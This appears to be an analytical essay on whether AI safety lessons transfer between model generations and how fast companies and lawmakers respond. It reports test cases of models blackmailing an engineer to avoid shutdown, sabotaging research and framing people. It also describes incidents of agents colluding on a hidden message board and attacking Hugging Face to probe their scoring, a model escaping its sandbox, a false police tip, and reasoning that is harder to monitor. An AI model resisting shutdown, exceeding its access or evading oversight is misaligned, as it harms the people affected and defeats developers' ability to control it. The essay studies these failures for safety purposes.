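Lessons from these models are useful later only if they still hold. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) provides the most detailed evidence. It studies a failure that Anthropic found in its Claude 4 models in 2025. Researchers had placed AI models from several companies in fictional dilemmas, and some of the models blackmailed an engineer to avoid being shut down.

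The researchers concluded that this behaviour arose mostly because safety training had not covered such situations, rather than because safety training had accidentally rewarded it or training in other skills had caused it. Nearly all of Claude 4's safety training had consisted of conversations, whereas in the tests the model worked by itself and used software tools. The model seems to have relied instead on what it had learned from ordinary text, including science fiction about dangerous AI. In one test it misbehaved more often when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude.

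One lesson is already out of date. Safety training based on conversations was good enough when people mainly talked to models, but not once the models began to take actions.

Kutasov and colleagues then compared ways to fix the problem in Claude Sonnet 4. The table gives the average rate of misbehaviour on three tests, in which the model could blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime. A token is a word or part of a word.

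| Additional training | Tokens | Rate of misbehaviour |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 22% |
| An AI behaves well in dilemmas like those in the tests | 30 million | 15% |
| The same, but the AI also reasons about its values | 30 million | About 3% |
| A larger set of these | 85 million | About 1% |
| An AI advises a person who faces a dilemma | 3 million | About 1% |

The model learned much more from good reasons than from good behaviour alone, which taught it surprisingly little even in dilemmas very similar to the tests. Training on advice was by far the most efficient, although in these conversations the user faces the dilemma and the AI only talks. The quality of the advice was crucial. When the researchers left out a step in which Claude rewrote each answer to fit its constitution (Anthropic's statement of how Claude should behave and why), the rate rose to 19%.

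Two methods reached 1%, but the model trained on advice did best overall on a broader audit of behaviour. Training on dilemmas like those in the tests improved the test scores without improving behaviour elsewhere as much. Anthropic had used that kind of training for Claude Sonnet 4.5, whose blackmail rate fell almost to zero. But in situations far from its training, Sonnet 4.5 misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, the first model to get the broader training. A company that tracked only the blackmail rate would have missed this problem.

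In another experiment, the researchers trained a model on documents about the constitution and fictional stories about well-behaved AIs. The stories weren't about blackmail, but the blackmail rate fell from 65% to 19%. In similar experiments, the benefit lasted through later reinforcement learning, even though that training could have erased it.

### Do they carry over to the next generation?

*Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) is less encouraging. Lindsey, who also works at Anthropic, wrote in December that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that efforts to shape Claude's character have often changed its behaviour only in narrow contexts.

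The two accounts can be reconciled. Kutasov and colleagues report the best methods they found after trying many, several of which generalised poorly, while Lindsey describes what often happens. It seems that good generalisation is possible but takes deliberate work, and that the obvious fix, training on the failure just observed, is one of the worst ways to achieve it.

These experiments mostly test whether a lesson carries over from one situation to another in the same model. For takeoff, we need to know whether it carries over to the next model, and there is little evidence on that. Anthropic has used the new methods in every model it has released since Opus 4.5 and has seen improvements. But it didn't release versions of those models without the methods for comparison, and Kutasov and colleagues acknowledge that they have no systematic evidence of how the methods scale.

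In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had AI agents invent training methods to reduce ten known failures, such as deception and flattery. The best methods also worked on models up to 4.7 times larger than the one the agents had practised on. This is encouraging, but a larger model isn't the same as a new generation, which may differ in what it can do and how the company trained it. Companies have changed their training methods a lot in the past two years.

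In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) give a reason to think such changes matter. They trained models on documents about the values each was meant to have, then gave them all identical alignment training. The models could end up with different values, depending on the documents. If earlier training can change the effect of later training this much, a method that worked on one model may have a different effect on its successor.

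The clearest change between model generations is that newer models are harder to monitor. Many current models write out their reasoning before they act, and developers have relied on reading it to catch misbehaviour, a skill that researchers spent years developing. According to Lindsey, Anthropic found that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. OpenAI has reported that the reasoning of GPT-6 Astra is harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. Lindsey's team is therefore working more on tools that inspect the model's internal activity directly.

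Poor transfer also explains how someone can be happy with current models and still worry about future ones. Evan Hubinger, another Anthropic researcher, wrote in *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (evhub, 2025) that most current models were pretty well aligned, but that he remained very worried about alignment in the future.

Chen and colleagues also gave 28 experienced researchers up to eight hours each to work on the same failures, and the best of the AI agents' methods beat the humans'. So AI may help researchers fix a failure very quickly once they can measure it. But the agents needed existing benchmarks, so they would be much less useful against a failure that nobody has noticed or knows how to measure.

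### Did the warnings change what companies did?

The response to Claude 4's blackmail is a case where the process worked. Anthropic noticed the problem during training in spring 2025, looked for the cause, and released a model with the broader fix about six months later, in November. The researchers checked the result on tests they hadn't used in training.

The warnings of 2026 were harder to handle because they came from real events. The table shows what happened, and its last column gives each known delay as the number of times AI task length doubles in that period, at the current rate of once every 3.6 months.

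| Warning | When people noticed | Response | Known delay | Doublings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4 models blackmail an engineer in tests, spring 2025 | During training | Broader safety training in Opus 4.5, November 2025 | About 6 months | 1.7 |
| OpenAI's agents share an unauthorised message board and attack Hugging Face, July 2026 | After the attack, though the board had existed for months | OpenAI announces a pause in some training on 18 August | Months to notice the board, then about 1 month | 0.3 for the last month |
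| An OpenAI research model gains limited internet access, September 2026 | By 20 September | OpenAI pauses training and evaluation of its most capable models until 1 October | Unknown | Unknown |
| Claude sends a false tip to a police website, July 2026 | About two months later | Anthropic suspends live internet access in internal evaluations and publishes a report on 9 October | 2 to 3 months | 0.6 to 0.8 |
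| No particular incident, November 2026 | Not applicable | Anthropic delays training its next model by at least six weeks | Not applicable | Not applicable |

thezvi's *The Pacing of the Frontier* recounts that OpenAI had trained models for months while they could all reach the same message board, and found out only because it was investigating an attack by some of them. OpenAI had meant to keep the agents isolated from one another, but METR's August investigation found that about 1,200 had communicated on the board and about 700 had joined the attack. If the agents had been more careful, or had attacked a target that was slower to notice, the board might have lasted much longer.

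OpenAI did act. *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reported that the company had paused frontier training and moved resources towards safety after an unreleased model escaped its sandbox, the closed environment meant to contain it. Axios described this as a two-week pause of some reinforcement learning. The September pause lasted 11 days. Together, the two pauses lasted less than a quarter of one doubling time.

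The changes that outlast the pauses are probably more important. In *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November, OpenAI reports that it now trains its most capable models without live internet access and that a central system can stop a training job's model output within 35 seconds of an order. The company also requires a review before staff may use a new model. But a company can give the order only after someone notices a problem, which took months in these cases.

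The Anthropic report of 9 October describes unintended actions by Claude during evaluations and the company's own use. One of them, the false tip, illustrates poor transfer well. According to Fortune, Claude Haiku 4.5 sent it. Kutasov and colleagues mention that Haiku 4.5 was one of only two released models that Anthropic trained on dilemmas like those in the blackmail tests. This is the sort of failure you would expect if a company had fixed little beyond what its tests measured, but one incident can't prove that the narrow training was to blame, and newer models have also misbehaved.

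Anthropic's delay in November was closer to preparation than to reaction, because no incident forced it. Amodei explains, in a passage quoted in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), that the company wanted better protection for its model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) and better alignment before it trained the next generation. *Anthropic Delays Its Next AI Model by Six Weeks* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the delay runs from November to January and that Anthropic will extend it if progress on safety and security falls short. OpenAI echoed the call for guardrails, according to *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026). OpenAI's chief scientist has also proposed common limits on pretraining, but *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026)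 argues that developers could game them.

### Why six weeks may postpone the danger by only three days

Amodei calls the six-week delay very substantial because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Lifland estimates that it will postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two or three days.

The AI Futures Project got this figure by running its model of AI progress with the delay included. The effect is small because Anthropic has delayed one large training run but is continuing the rest of its research. Its researchers can keep looking for better methods, using their existing models to help, and apply what they find when the run begins. They lose the extra help the new model would have given them if it had been ready six weeks sooner.

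A calculation with made-up speeds shows how small that loss can be. Suppose existing models make research twice as fast as it would be without AI, and the new model would make it 2.1 times as fast. If the new model is six weeks late, researchers do 84 days' worth of unaided research in those 42 days instead of 88.2. Once they have the new model, they need 2 days to make up the missing 4.2 days' worth.

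The loss would be larger if the new model were much better than the old one, or if the company needed the finished model to find out what to try next. Lifland thinks the estimate is slightly too low. A commenter on StanislavKrym's post pointed out that Anthropic is moving many researchers from capabilities to safety, which might slow it down more than the delay.

Anthropic has also adopted an experimental 14-day wait before using a new frontier model for capabilities research. If the company keeps to it throughout takeoff, this should slow progress more than the six-week delay, because it applies to every new model and each delay also postpones work on the next one. Lifland expects the wait to postpone full automation of AI research by about two weeks and automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock,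 2026) uses the same group's latest takeoff model and finds that a 14-day wait would delay superintelligence by 37 days.

They also point out that this is far less than the extra year or two Amodei has said he wants. They calculate that each day of a 60-day wait delays superintelligence by 2.1 days. If that ratio held for longer waits, a company would have to keep every new model out of its research for nearly six months to gain one year.

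Amodei and Lifland can both be right, because they are measuring different things. Releasing a product six weeks late can lose a company a lot of business even if its research hardly slows down. The delay could also be worthwhile without postponing anything if Anthropic uses it to protect the next model from theft. But a government that counted six weeks without a training run as six extra weeks to prepare would badly overestimate the time it had gained.

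### How fast did lawmakers move?

The European Commission proposed the EU AI Act in April 2021, and the Act came into force in August 2024. Its rules for general-purpose models, the kind behind ChatGPT, started to apply a year later. California's SB 53, which requires large AI developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents, took effect just under a year after it was introduced. But it followed SB 1047, a stricter bill that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in September 2024, so a fairer count would start when that bill was introduced.

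| Law | Proposed | In force | Months | Doublings at one per 7 months | Doublings at one per 3.6 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | April 2021 | August 2024 | 39 | 5.6 | 10.9 |
| Its rules for general-purpose models | April 2021 | August 2025 | 51 | 7.3 | 14.3 |
| SB 53 | January 2025 | January 2026 | 12 | 1.7 | 3.3 |
| SB 53, counting from SB 1047 | February 2024 | January 2026 | 23 | 3.3 | 6.3 |

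The 7-month rate better shows how far AI advanced while legislators were working on the EU law. At that rate, the length of tasks AI could complete grew about 160-fold between the Commission's proposal and the rules for general-purpose models. The last column is more useful for someone starting to write a law now.

The slow European process had one advantage: legislators already had a bill they could amend when ChatGPT appeared in November 2022. The Commission's original text had no rules for general-purpose models, and legislators added them during the negotiations. These rules took 32 months from ChatGPT's release to take effect, much less time than the Act as a whole. But the Commission wasn't due to gain the power to fine the models' developers until August 2026, just after the attack on Hugging Face.

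California learned from the failure of SB 1047. After vetoing the bill, Newsom asked a group of experts for advice, and SB 53 drew on their recommendations. The new law demands less than SB 1047 would have, mainly requiring transparency instead of imposing safety duties enforced by lawsuits. Companies must report a critical safety incident within 15 days, or within 24 hours if people are in imminent danger of death or serious injury. Both deadlines run from when the company discovers the incident, so the law does nothing about incidents that go undiscovered for months. Most of its categories of critical incident involve death or injury, so it is unclear how many of this year's warnings it covers.

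SB 53's definition of a frontier model may also be out of date. It includes only models trained with more than 10^26 operations. That seemed a reasonable way to pick out the most capable models in 2025, but most of Anthropic's 2026 models fall below the threshold. The EU's threshold for its strictest duties is ten times lower and should cover more of them. California's legislators foresaw the problem and required a state department to recommend changes to the definitions every year from 2027, a safeguard that the first American rules on recombinant DNA lacked. The legislature will still have to pass another law to adopt the changes.

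Governments have moved faster when they didn't need a new law. The Los Angeles Times reported that California sued OpenAI in November 2026, about four months after the attack, alleging that the attack was the foreseeable result of poor safeguards. In September the White House agreed with China to set up a hotline for reporting AI incidents. This supports the argument that governments can do a lot with existing powers while legislators wait. But a lawsuit comes after the harm, and a hotline is useful only if someone has noticed an incident.

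### Were the conditions for learning in place?

So far the warnings have come before anything irreversible, and people have survived them easily, partly through luck. The 700 agents that attacked Hugging Face seem mainly to have been trying to find out how OpenAI was scoring them, which is a fairly harmless goal. The same lapse in supervision would have been much more dangerous with more capable agents pursuing a different goal.

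It is less clear whether the warnings apply to the next stage. Researchers now know that teaching a model reasons works better than training it on particular cases, and that finding, at least, has held across several releases. They also know that two companies' newest models are harder to monitor than their predecessors. Developers can't assume that any method will keep working for even a year.

AI companies have been more willing to pause than a simple model of a race would predict. Two leading companies have each held back some of their work this year while their rivals carried on, and one did so without an incident prompting it. But they chose the length of every pause themselves, and none lasted long enough to threaten their position. Nobody knows whether they would stop for six months, or at all if a rival were about to overtake them.

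Detection has been the slowest part of the response and has received the least attention. The first months of each incident passed without a response because nobody had noticed it. Companies generally acted within a month or two of learning about a problem, or about half a doubling, while governments need between three and fourteen doublings to pass a law. In these cases, halving the time it takes to detect that a model has done something it shouldn't would have gained more than any of the pauses did, without requiring any company to fall behind.
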